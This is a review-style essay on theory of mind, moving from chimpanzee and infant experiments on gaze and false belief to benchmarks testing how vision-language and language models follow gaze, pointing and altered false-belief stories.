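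*Snipping or Editing?* gives Povinelli and Vonk's description of an animal that only reads behaviour. It stores behaviours and regularities across them, knows which tend to go together, and uses this to estimate what another animal will do next. An animal that reads minds needs the same knowledge, because it can't observe mental states directly. It has to notice that another animal's face was towards the food before it can conclude that that animal saw it. When an experimenter changes what an animal can see, something observable normally changes too, such as the position of a barrier. So any behaviour that follows from "she saw it, so she knows" also follows from "her face was towards it, so she will act this way". Philosophers call this the logical problem.

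Povinelli's own experiments had given him reasons for doubt. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes one from 1990. A person called the Knower was in the room while someone hid food under one of four cups. A second person, the Guesser, came in afterwards, and then each of the two pointed to a cup. Two chimpanzees learned to choose the Knower's cup. In the next stage both people stayed in the room, but the Guesser had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees still favoured the Knower, but in the first five they did no better than chance. If they had understood why being in the room mattered, they should have seen at once that the bag mattered too. They may instead have learned a second rule, about bags, during the test.

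Povinelli and Eddy (1996) let young chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. In some trials, the other person wore a blindfold or had a bucket over her head. The chimpanzees followed people's gaze, but in these trials they begged about equally from both people. They did choose correctly when one person had her back turned, but a rule about which way people face would explain that. As Johnson, Slaughter and Carey note in *Whose gaze will infants follow?* (1998), Povinelli and Eddy argued that apes could have evolved to follow eye gaze without attributing any mental state to the gazer.

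Hare, Call and Tomasello (2000) got a different result by making chimpanzees compete for food instead of beg for it. They released a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee into an enclosure with two pieces of food, one visible to both and the other only to the subordinate. The subordinates strongly preferred the piece that the dominant couldn't see. Povinelli's laboratory had trouble replicating the competitive experiments, but *Vicarious representation* reports that other researchers have since replicated them with sufficient controls.

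In 2001, three of the same researchers asked whether subordinates also keep track of what a dominant saw earlier.

 A trainer hid food on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers while the subordinate watched. The dominant's door was open in some trials and closed in others. Both ways of explaining the subordinate's behaviour fit every situation:

| Situation | If the subordinate attributes sight and knowledge | If it follows a behaviour rule |
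|---|---|---|
| Dominant's door open during hiding | The dominant saw the food and knows where it is, so hold back | A dominant that was visible during hiding usually gets the food, so hold back |
| Dominant's door closed during hiding | The dominant doesn't know, so go | No dominant was visible, so go |
| Door open, but a different dominant competes | The newcomer doesn't know, so go | This dominant wasn't visible, so go |
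| Door open at first, but closed when the trainer moved the food | The dominant doesn't know the new place, so go | The dominant wasn't visible at the last hiding, so go |

The subordinates' behaviour broadly fitted both columns. Heyes also suggests that a dominant who knows where the food is may get there faster and scare the subordinate off. The subordinate would then be reacting to what the dominant does now, and wouldn't need to remember anything about the door.

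*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Call and Tomasello's conclusion that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but probably don't understand false beliefs. *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (Halina 2015) defends this kind of conclusion against the logical problem. Halina argues that data support a hypothesis only if the experiment could have shown that hypothesis to be false. The competitive experiments could have shown the mind-reading hypothesis to be false, because the subordinates might have ignored what the dominant could see. The experiments did not test the behaviour rule comparably, because a sceptic could have explained a different result with a different rule.

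Halina's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats a rule invented after the experiment as an equal rival to belief attribution. It doesn't help much against a rule stated in advance, and the rule about where people last faced an object is easy to state in advance. To distinguish that rule from belief attribution, researchers need a case where their predictions differ.

### What infants will follow

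Infants' gaze following raises the same problem, since an infant might turn because she thinks an adult sees something or because turning has been rewarded before. Johnson and colleagues tested 12-month-olds with a furry brown object about the size of a dog. In some conditions the object had a face, and in some it reacted to the infant, beeping when the infant made a sound and flashing lights when the infant moved. For other infants it beeped and flashed just as much, but regardless of what they did. After a minute the object turned 45 degrees towards one of two targets.

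The researchers counted each infant's looks in the direction of the turn and subtracted looks the other way. The average was 1.62 when a person turned, 1.54 for the reactive object with a face, 1.35 for the reactive object without a face and 1.18 for the unreactive object with a face. For the unreactive object without a face, it was −0.46, not significantly different from zero. The infants therefore followed the turns of an object with no eyes only if it had reacted to them.

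A reflex to follow anything that turns can't explain this, because the object the infants ignored had the same shape and turned in the same way. Johnson and colleagues think the infants treated the objects they followed as beings with intentions. In a separate study, adults described the object in mental terms ("it was looking around the room") in exactly the conditions where infants followed it. But the researchers accept that their findings aren't conclusive, and an infant could have learned that it is useful to look where responsive things turn. The experiment shows that infants are selective about what they follow, which is compatible with a fairly abstract behaviour rule.

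### Replacing the person with an arrow

Heyes thinks the debate has paid too much attention to behaviour rules and too little to simpler processes that are not specialized for dealing with people. She calls these processes submentalizing, and they include automatic shifts of attention towards whatever something points at.

Her main example is an experiment in which adults saw a cartoon figure in the middle of a room with dots on the walls, and had to say quickly how many dots there were. They were slower and made more mistakes when some of the dots were behind the figure, so that it "saw" fewer than they did. This could be because people can't help working out what someone else sees, but it could also be because the figure's nose, chest and toes point to one side of the room. If these features draw attention to the dots on that side, participants may start counting those dots and then have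 to correct the total.

To test this, Santiesteban, Heyes and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow. The arrow slowed people just as much. Since an arrow can't see anything, the original effect was not good evidence that people were tracking what the figure saw. People may still process figures and arrows differently, with effects that happen to be the same size, but anyone who believes this needs other evidence.

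Even if a person had produced a larger effect than the arrow, the arrow control would have shown only that something about people mattered. The participants might still have been using a rule about how people behave.

### A blindfold that the subject has worn

In 1998 Heyes proposed another control, building on an unpublished dissertation from 1975. An animal first tries on two pairs of goggles that differ on the outside only in colour. It can see through one pair but not the other. Then it watches someone else wearing one of the pairs. Because the animal knows the goggles only from wearing them itself, it has had no chance to learn a rule about how people in red or blue goggles behave.

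Meltzoff and Brooks ran a version with blindfolds and 18-month-olds, as Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. Some infants wore an ordinary blindfold, and others wore a trick one that looked opaque but let them see out. The infants then watched a blindfolded adult turn towards a toy, and those who had worn the trick blindfold followed her "gaze" more. The adult looked and acted the same for both groups, so a rule based only on her appearance and movements would have given them the same prediction.

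Senju and colleagues (2011) extended this to false beliefs. They gave 18-month-old infants either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that the infants could see through. The infants then watched a puppet take away an object while a person was blindfolded. Only those who had worn the opaque blindfold looked in advance to where the person would wrongly expect to find the object. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), ran a similar test with apes. One group learned that a barrier was see-through from close up, and the other that it was opaque from any distance. Both groups then watched the same video, in which a man went behind the barrier while someone else moved an object. The apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked more often to where he would falsely believe the object to be.

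Other results with animals are less clear. Lonardo and colleagues describe an experiment in which chimpanzees ignored whether a person's mask was see-through when they followed her gaze, but preferred to steal food from under a lid that was opaque from her side. Lonardo and colleagues' own experiments, with 92 pet dogs, found no sign that dogs apply their own experience to people. In the first, 32 dogs learned which of two coloured tunnels had a transparent screen inside and which had an opaque one. When an experimenter sat out of sight making chopping noises, 23 of the dogs went first to the transparent tunnel, where they could watch her. But the dogs were no more likely to follow her gaze through that tunnel than through the opaque one.

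Dogs do well on many ordinary tests of this kind. They respond to whether a person's eyes are open and whether an ordinary barrier blocks her view. Their failure with the tunnels suggests that they pass these tests by reading visible cues, although something else about the tunnel task could have caused the failure.

The philosopher Robert Lurz and the psychologist Josef Perner object that a behaviour rule might still cover the new case. An infant who wears the trick blindfold learns that it is transparent. She may already have a rule that people act appropriately towards things when nothing opaque lies between their eyes and those things. By combining the two, she can make the right prediction without thinking about what the adult sees. Heyes accepts that this is possible, but points out that no independent evidence shows that animals or people think about transparency this way, and that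 neither critic has outlined a workable experiment to find out.

The objection is fair, but it requires a much more abstract rule than "people search where they last faced". The rule has to include whether one can see through something, which an infant finds out only by looking. A creature that has this rule is already close to having a concept of seeing.

A more important limitation for belief is that the blindfold gives the ape a new way to work out whether someone saw an event, but no new link between seeing and acting. The ape could use its experience of the barrier to work out that the man didn't see the object move, then apply the old rule that people search where they last saw a thing. Passing would therefore show that the ape attributes perceptual access, but not necessarily belief.

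Butterfill and Apperly describe a middle position that allows for this, called minimal theory of mind, which Heyes considers the most promising account of what animals might do. An animal with minimal theory of mind understands that others "register" an object at the place where they last encountered it and will act as if it is still there. In a story about a moved book, registering works like belief. But people can have beliefs about things that have never existed, such as ghosts, and nobody can register such things. A test that only involves moved objects can't distinguish registering from belief.

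### How solid are the infant and ape results?

In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds keep track of false beliefs. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the experiment, in which a toy moved while a person was away. The infants looked longer when she then searched the toy's new location than when she searched where she had left it, suggesting surprise. Researchers soon found similar results by recording where infants look just before a person acts and by observing how infants try to help someone who is mistaken.

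Apes have passed both of these other kinds of test. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016) reports that apes of three species looked in advance to where a person wrongly believed an object to be. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, a person tried to open the box where he had left an object, although it was now in another box. Apes tended to choose the box that held the object, apparently inferring that he wanted the object. When he simply did not know where it was, they chose at random.

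The infant results have been hard to replicate. Schuwerk and Rakoczy (2021), in *Social Interaction in Infancy*, counted about 30 published studies in which children under three appeared to understand false beliefs, and noted that the best-known studies had only 10 to 25 infants per condition. Other researchers have published failed replications for all three methods. Infants' scores on the different tasks also correlate weakly or not at all. The evidence is much stronger for the spoken test that children pass at about age four. A single analysis from 2001 covered 178 studies and over 4,000 children.

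Two of the original authors took part in one of the failed replications. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds with the original films. Even when the children could predict the person's action without considering her beliefs, only about half looked to where she was about to act, so the method failed even before it tested false belief. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) had already failed twice to replicate the original result, with 48 and then 78 children, in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*.

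ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that pool their participants, then ran a much larger study with new films, reported in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether people look in different places depending on whether a character knows where something is, which requires less than an understanding of false belief. The 703 adults showed the predicted difference, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not, even though toddlers in pilot studies had correctly anticipated simple actions aimed at a goal. The researchers could not tell whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

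Even the successful infant experiments may not show that infants attribute beliefs. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that a child could pass some of these tasks by tracking only whether a person knows something. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) showed 16-month-olds one person acquiring a true or false belief and then a different person searching. The infants expected the second person to act on the first person's belief, even though she had no way of having it. An infant who understood beliefs as adults do would know that they belong to particular people.

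*Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) argues that the films usually used in false-belief studies give children little reason to care what a stranger believes about a toy. Beliefs matter more when someone's action affects another person. For example, throwing away a bag with someone's lunch in it is cruel if you know the lunch is there, but a mistake if you think the bag is empty.

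Schuwerk and Rakoczy's conclusion on whether infants have a full theory of mind is "We don't know yet", and the ManyBabies result doesn't change it. Senju and colleagues' blindfold experiment is the test best able to exclude behaviour rules, but its result is uncertain too, because it measured where infants looked in advance, the method that has failed most conspicuously. Meltzoff and Brooks's blindfold result doesn't have this weakness because it relies on ordinary gaze following, but it concerns only what infants understand about seeing.

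Airenti (2015), in *Theory of mind*, notes that no one has demonstrated that spoken tests and looking tests measure the same thing. Language models mostly take the spoken kind, so even a firm result based on where infants look would be weak evidence about what a model's answers mean.

### Judging a model by its answers or by its computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models comes from using one phrase for different claims. People who say a model "has" theory of mind may mean that it gives the same answers people give. They may also mean that it uses the same computation as people to get from the observed actions to those answers. A stronger claim still is that this computation works like a theory, which assumes that beliefs and desires cause actions and works backwards from the actions to infer them.

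Hu and colleagues compare predicting behavior without attributing beliefs to multiplying with a stored table. A model that looks up every product matches people's answers but hasn't learned to multiply. If developers add each problem it gets wrong to the table, its score will rise while its method stays the same. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend using openly available models that stay fixed, so that a higher score can't come from adding the test to the training data.

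Their other example involves a test in which psychologists put a mark, such as a red dot, on a child's forehead and take it as a sign of self-recognition if the child sees a mirror and touches the mark. A robot programmed only to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would also pass. That wouldn't show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children, because what a pass means depends on how else the test taker could have passed.

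Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge models by how they compute their answers. They also say that most of the favourable evidence so far is about whether models' answers match people's, while much of the unfavourable evidence, such as failures on altered false-belief stories, is meant to show that models compute their answers differently from people. Both kinds of finding can therefore be correct.

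Their standard is difficult to apply because psychologists haven't agreed on what computation people use. People might reason backwards from a theory, imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or infer a mental state directly from visible features. A model that uses a behaviour rule may be doing what people do on an easy question. Researchers have examined models' internal activity for information about true and false beliefs, but finding that information doesn't show that a model uses it to answer.

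Researchers can still test how far an ability extends. Hu and colleagues recommend AGENT, a benchmark in which a model might learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, then be tested on scenes where the character saves effort by going through a hole in a barrier. As in the blindfold control, success on familiar cases doesn't by itself give the model the answer to the new one.

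The blindfold control is hard to put into a written test. An infant learns that the trick blindfold is see-through by wearing it, but a language model has to learn this from the story, and it can then apply a rule about people who can see. The model has probably also read many stories about disguises, one-way mirrors and people peeking through blindfolds, so researchers can't easily know what is new to it.

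Whether the model's computation matters depends on how the score will be used. A model that follows a reliable behaviour rule is good enough for answering more stories like Sean's. But someone needs to know how the model produced those answers to infer from them how it will handle a photograph of a man glancing at a cup.

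## How well vision-language models follow gaze and pointing

To tell which cup a man in a photograph is glancing at, a model has to find his face, judge the direction of his head and eyes, extend a line from his eyes, and pick the object it reaches. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong answer, and the answer alone doesn't show which step failed. If a model got each of the four steps right 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would name the right cup about 66% of the time.

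Finding the face is usually easy, and many tests skip this step by giving the model the coordinates of a box around the head. The direction of the eyes is harder to judge than that of the head because the eyes take up so few pixels. The model also has to work out the line of sight in three dimensions from a flat picture, where a man who seems to be looking at a vase may be looking past it at a window. If several objects lie near the line of sight, everyday knowledge helps, such as knowing that someone holding a phone is probably looking at it.

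Specialised gaze models, which output a location in the image instead of text, follow gaze well on ordinary pictures. *PAGE* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that did better than people on seven of nine measures across three standard sets of photographs and videos. It processes the whole scene and a close-up of the head separately, then combines them. Adding the close-up to a simpler version of the model reduced its error on all three sets, probably because a close-up preserves detail around the eyes. The correct answers in these sets are human judgements, which vary, so a model can be closer to the consensus than one person is.

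But in ordinary pictures, where people mostly face what they are looking at, following the head is often enough.

### When the head and the eyes disagree

The 1,360 photographs by Zhang and colleagues test whether models follow a man's eyes rather than his head, because in some of them the two point at different objects. He kept his head still for these conflict photographs, so only his eyes changed from one to the next. In a second set his head and eyes point at the same object, and in a third he turned his head however he found comfortable. The researchers registered their design and statistical tests in advance, which prevented them from choosing the tests that gave the most striking results.

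They had already tried 111 vision-language models on 900 pilot photographs, and 94 of these did not do significantly better than guessing. In the main study, they tested five models and two systems built or trained to find gaze targets. The results for the photographs in which the man turned his head freely include the following:

| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
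| People (pilot photographs) | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE, a specialised gaze model | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The human figures come from 59 people who each saw 45 of the pilot photographs, which show two women instead of the man. The researchers consider the two sets about equally hard. GPT-4o's similar scores on both sets are only weak support for this, because a model so close to guessing would score similarly even if people found one set much easier. Still, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 88% and 46%. None of the participants saw the conflict photographs, so the study has no human score for those.

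GPT-5.2 chose the right object in 45% of the photographs where head and eyes agreed. Where they conflicted, it chose the right object in 28%, about what guessing would give. Conflict photographs contain more objects on average, because a table with four objects allows three mismatches for each head position and a table with two allows only one. By a rough calculation, the extra objects would lower a guesser's score by three or four percentage points, far less than the 17-point drop.

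The pictures that differ only in the eyes are a more direct test, because someone who reads the eyes should give a different answer to each picture in a series. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer throughout about 58% of the series, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. In half of the series where it repeated its answer, it chose the object that the man's head was facing. In the other half it chose some other object, so it was ignoring the eyes without judging the head's direction accurately either. This fits its score of only 45% when the head alone was enough to find the answer.

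Every model the researchers tested did worse when the head and eyes pointed in different directions. For those cases with at least three objects, they also compared how often each model chose the head's target and the eyes' target. Excluding answers that were neither, GPT-5.2 chose the head's target 62% of the time when the objects were far apart and 52% when they were close together.

The models differed in whether eye direction influenced their answers. If it did, a model's answers should move further from the object the head is facing as the eyes turn further from that object. GPT-4o showed this pattern, so the researchers classed it as "head-dominant". They classed GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL as "head-only". GPT-5.2 was a borderline case, because the effect narrowly missed statistical significance overall (p = 0.054) and did appear when the objects were far apart. GPT-5.2 also did better on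 photographs taken from the front, where differences in eye position are easier to see. It is therefore safer to say that GPT-5.2 makes little use of the eyes than that it cannot detect them.

### Why models follow the head

Zhang and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Low resolution is not enough to explain the failure, because people could do the task with images of 448 by 448 pixels, and GPT-5.2 scored 39% on a sample of 100 photographs both at that size and at 1,024 by 1,024. Trouble matching names to objects is also unlikely, since another vision-language model put a named object in the wrong place in only 25 of 8,000 cases. Explaining the procedure to the models made little difference. Half of the 16 prompts told them to find the face, then the eyes, and then either trace the line of sight or imagine how the eyes would look for each object. These instructions made a significant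 difference only to InternLM-XComposer2, whose accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Among the pilot models, neither size nor release date predicted accuracy.

The researchers think the main cause is training data. Pictures from the internet seldom show eyes in detail, and still more rarely show someone whose eyes and head point at different things, so a model can learn to rely on the head and seldom be wrong. To test this, they trained Gaze-LLE further on 70% of their pilot and main photographs and tested it on another 20%. Its accuracy rose as follows:

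| Photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Head and eyes agree | 62.8% | 70.0% |
| Head turned freely | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Head and eyes conflict | 15.7% | 34.2% |

Before the extra training, Gaze-LLE did much worse than guessing on the conflict photographs, as expected of a model that follows the head. The extra training more than doubled its score, to 34.2%, so the head bias comes at least partly from how the model was trained. But that score is still only slightly better than guessing, so Gaze-LLE had learned to rely less on the head without learning to judge gaze well from the eyes. It also scored about 98% on the photographs it was trained on, which suggests that it memorised many of them. The researchers divided the photographs at random, so the same people and objects appear in the training and test sets, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the improvement would carry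 over to people the model hasn't seen.

The small number of photographs may be the cause, as the researchers suggest. Or the vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, may discard detail around the eyes before the rest of the model can use it. Gaze-LLE uses a general-purpose encoder that its developers kept fixed while training the model to find gaze targets.

### Locating a target, with and without written reasoning

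Zhang and colleagues told models to answer with a letter and no reasoning, and GPT-5.2 complied every time. This may have lowered the scores. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) tested how written reasoning affects performance on the EyeVLM benchmark. In one task, the model gets a picture and a box around someone's head and must give the coordinates of the point that person is looking at. The other tasks are about social gaze, such as whether two people are looking at each other or sharing attention.

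The researchers tried four prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model. The score for shared attention in the table below is F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Angular error is the angle, measured from the head, between the model's point and the correct one.

| Prompt | Angular error (lower is better) | Shared attention, F1 (higher is better) |
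|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.5° | 0.630 |
| Invitation to reason step by step | 36.2° | 0.608 |
| List of steps to reason through | 33.5° | 0.633 |
| Steps and two worked examples | 30.7° | 0.538 |

Written reasoning made Qwen3-VL-8B much better at locating the target but no better at judging shared attention, and the worked examples made it clearly worse at judging shared attention. The improvement in locating targets contrasts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that spelling out the steps made almost no difference, but their models had to give a letter straight away, while Qwen3-VL-8B could write down its conclusion at each step and use it in the next.

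The reasoning may not have improved the model's reading of the eyes, though. The list of steps asked it to consider the head and eyes, but also to describe the scene, say what the person was doing and list plausible targets. In ordinary photographs, the other steps would help it guess what someone in that situation would look at. They would help much less with a table of unrelated objects, so written reasoning might do little for the conflict photographs.

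Larger commercial models did better than Qwen3-VL-8B. On 1,000 photographs, when the prompt included the steps and worked examples, the average angular error was 16.4° for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.4° for GPT-5.4 Thinking, compared with 11.0° for a specialised gaze model. On the full test set, one person's answers also differed from the reference by an average of 11.0°. If the target is 10 centimetres from the head on a printed photograph, an error of 11.0° misses it by about 2 centimetres, 16.4° by about 3 and 22.4° by about 4. A model can therefore get the general direction right and still choose the wrong one of two neighbouring cups.

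Training Qwen3-VL-8B on gaze questions reduced its error on the same photographs from 29.9° to about 14°, which is lower than either commercial model's error. The training left its vision encoder unchanged, so much of the initial error must have come from how the model used visual information it already had.

### Judging whether two people share attention

The commercial models seem to come closer to specialist level on social gaze. When asked whether two people were sharing attention, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 0.726 and GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.717, against 0.817 for the specialised model. Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions depend less on geometry and more on a general understanding of social situations, which models can learn from text.

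But F1 understates the gap. Half of the pairs in this test were sharing attention, so a program that always answered "yes" would be right half the time and find every true case, giving an F1 of 0.667. The commercial models score only 0.05 to 0.06 above that, and the specialised model scores 0.15 above it.

The researchers' checks on Qwen3-VL-8B support this caution. The researchers measured how well it ranked pairs that shared attention above pairs that didn't, using a score for which chance is about 0.5. With the picture, the model scored 0.537, the same as a text-only language model that received just the question and the positions of the two heads. The researchers did not report this check for Gemini or GPT, so some of those models' success may also come from a tendency to say "yes".

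The models were better at judging whether two people are looking at each other than at judging shared attention. Adding the picture raised Qwen3-VL-8B's ranking score to 0.731, well above chance, and GPT-5.4 Thinking had an F1 of 0.879, close to the specialised model's 0.902. Two faces turned towards each other are easy to see even if the eyes are not, whereas recognising shared attention requires following two lines of sight to the same place.

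Even a model that answered every question about shared attention correctly would not be taking part in joint attention in the stricter sense, which requires each party to be aware of sharing it. The task in EyeVLM is to decide whether two people in a still picture are looking at the same target. Two strangers watching one television would qualify even if neither had noticed the other. The model is a third party, and the people in the picture can't notice what it attends to or respond to it. The difference between taking part and looking on can matter in practice. Moll and colleagues found that 14-month-olds learned something from sharing toys with an adult that they did not learn from watching her share them with someone else.

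To test participation, researchers would need a live exchange in which a person shows a model something, notices whether the model has followed, and adjusts. The model would also have to respond to being noticed.

### Naming the target without knowing the direction

A model may name the right object without following anyone's gaze, because people in ordinary scenes are more likely to look at some things than others. *VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this. They turned an existing set of gaze photographs into 489,000 questions and answers. Some are about what a person is looking at, and others are about which of eight directions the person is looking in, such as up or down-left.

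GPT-5 described the target better than any other commercial model tested, but gave the correct direction only 43.6% of the time, compared with 48.8% for Claude 4 Opus and 57.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guessing evenly among the eight directions would give 12.5%, so all three models could detect gaze direction to some extent. GPT-5's lower direction score suggests that it did not find its targets mainly by following gaze, since that should also have made it better than the others at giving directions.

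A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Before this training, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the correct direction 33.4% of the time. Training it only to describe targets raised this to 45.3%, and training it on all the question types raised it to 85.6%. Description training alone produced nearly half of the full improvement in descriptions, but less than a quarter of the full improvement in directions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a model trained only on descriptions has not practiced answering questions about direction.

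The scores for descriptions are also less trustworthy than those for directions. Wang, Cui and colleagues used the same Qwen model to write the reference descriptions and grade the answers, which may favour other Qwen models. The reference directions instead come from head and target positions that people marked on the photographs.

### Following a pointing finger

Pointing should be easier to follow than gaze because a hand is larger than an eye and people usually point on purpose. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models follow pointing in pictures shown from the pointer's own viewpoint, as smart glasses would record them. Each picture shows a pointing hand, and the model might be asked what "this" is, what it is for or what is written on it. Most of the pictures are computer-generated. For these, a program aimed the index finger at a chosen object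 and checked that nothing stood between the fingertip and the object. For the rest, eight volunteers wearing smart glasses pointed at things in shops, streets and homes, and named them aloud to provide the correct answers.

People scored 95.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 62.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 62.3% and GPT-5.2 Instant 59.3%. Random guessing scored 30.2%. The researchers examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Most often, the model either chose something right next to the fingertip instead of following the line of the finger, or ignored the gesture and chose something conspicuous. In one picture, a shopper points at a white jacket, but the finger appears closer to a brown one, and both models got it wrong.

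The effect of question wording also suggests that models were not using the gesture properly. On the computer-generated pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.5% when the question just said "this" but only 51.0% when it mentioned "the object I am pointing at". An explicit mention of pointing ought to help a model that can follow a finger. On the real pictures, however, the wording made almost no difference to Gemini's score.

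Training on the computer-generated pictures raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 58.3% to 81.4% on new pictures of that kind and from 58.1% to 72.0% on the real ones. So the model did more than memorise the computer-generated scenes, although real arms and backgrounds were harder.

This benchmark resembles the infant tests only loosely. An infant usually faces the person pointing and can use that person's head, eyes and finger together, whereas a camera on the pointer's own head shows only a hand. Many of the questions also require reading a label or knowing what an object is for, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model followed the finger to the wrong object. But Li and colleagues found that most of the mistakes they examined were in locating the object rather than in reasoning about it afterwards.

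### Newer models

Models have improved since GPT-5.2. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LookAnything*, tested 33 of them in November 2026 on a benchmark of 8,000 questions about people in ordinary scenes. They also built a gaze model of their own, LookAnything, by training a small vision-language model on about 303,000 similar questions. The results include:

| Model | Picks the target from several options | Names the direction (four options) | Tells whether someone is looking at the camera |
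|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2% | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 73.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.9% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.0% | 57.3% | 82.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.5% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| LookAnything | 76.4% | 86.3% | 84.7% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was 21 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on directions, but only 8 points more accurate on targets. Head direction is often enough to choose among four broad directions, but choosing between objects close together takes more precision. Some of the wrong options are also altered descriptions of objects, so a model can get the target wrong for reasons unrelated to gaze. On eye contact with the camera, the best general models have nearly caught up with LookAnything.

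LookAnything has an advantage in this comparison because most of its training questions come from the same picture collections as the test. Even so, it shows that a small model can learn a lot. The model that Tang and colleagues started from named the right direction only 23.7% of the time, slightly below chance. Keeping the vision encoder fixed during training reduced the average score on multiple-choice questions from 85.2% to 77.4%. The encoder therefore seems to lose some useful detail unless training adjusts it, but most of the improvement came even with the encoder fixed.

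Some models also have trouble with the apparently easy step of finding the right person. When a description such as "the man in the black suit" fits more than one person, the correct answer is that it's unclear who is meant. On such questions, LookAnything had an F1 of 0.805 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.621, but GPT-5.6 Sol had only 0.048, so it almost never gave that answer.

None of the tasks on Tang and colleagues' benchmark separates eye direction from head direction. Gaze-LLE came close to human accuracy on ordinary photographs but scored 15.7% on the conflict photographs. The newer models may therefore have improved by reading eyes better or by making better use of heads and surroundings. The newest general model in Zhang and colleagues' main study was GPT-5.2, and testing its successors on the same photographs would be a simple way to find out.

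## How wording can answer a belief question

A model can answer a question about a character's belief from surface cues in the story or question, just as it can judge gaze in a photograph from the head and ignore the eyes. It may recognise the plot of the false-belief test and give the usual answer, favour whichever place the story names first or last, or react to the verb in the question.

To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, researchers change a few words of a story so that the right answer changes but the shortcut still gives the old one.

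### The bag of popcorn

Early in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave false-belief tasks to several language models and concluded that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children. In the 2024 version of the study, according to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski controversially concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models unplanned, or the classic tests don't measure it in people. For the 2024 version, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories so that models couldn't answer from memory (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026), but the plots were not new.

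In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the ending of "She believes that the bag is full of".

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she has no reason to trust the label, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95%. Different strategies would answer the two versions as follows:

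| Strategy | Opaque bag (right answer: chocolate) | Transparent bag (right answer: popcorn) |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what Sam can see, and so what she believes | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Recognise the plot and repeat the label | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Take "believes" as a sign that she is wrong | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Name the food mentioned first | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Name the food mentioned last | Popcorn | Popcorn |
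| Say what is really in the bag | Popcorn | Popcorn |

GPT-3.5 chose chocolate both times, which fits the plot and verb strategies. The table also shows why testers need both versions, since a model that only ever says what is in the bag would pass the altered story. (A behaviour rule, such as "people go by the label unless they can see the contents", would pass both, so the logical problem remains.)

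Ullman also tried a different ending: "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating". With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. It treated Sam as mistaken when the sentence contained "believes" and leaned towards the right food when it didn't. Even this preference was fragile, as Ullman had earlier reported the opposite result and later traced the difference to an accidental double space in the prompt.

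Ullman wrote eight altered stories in all. In one, Sam fills the bag with popcorn and writes the false label herself, yet GPT-3.5 put the probability that she believes it holds chocolate at 87%. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. But when Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 put the probability of the basket at 99%, even though Mark had moved the cat.

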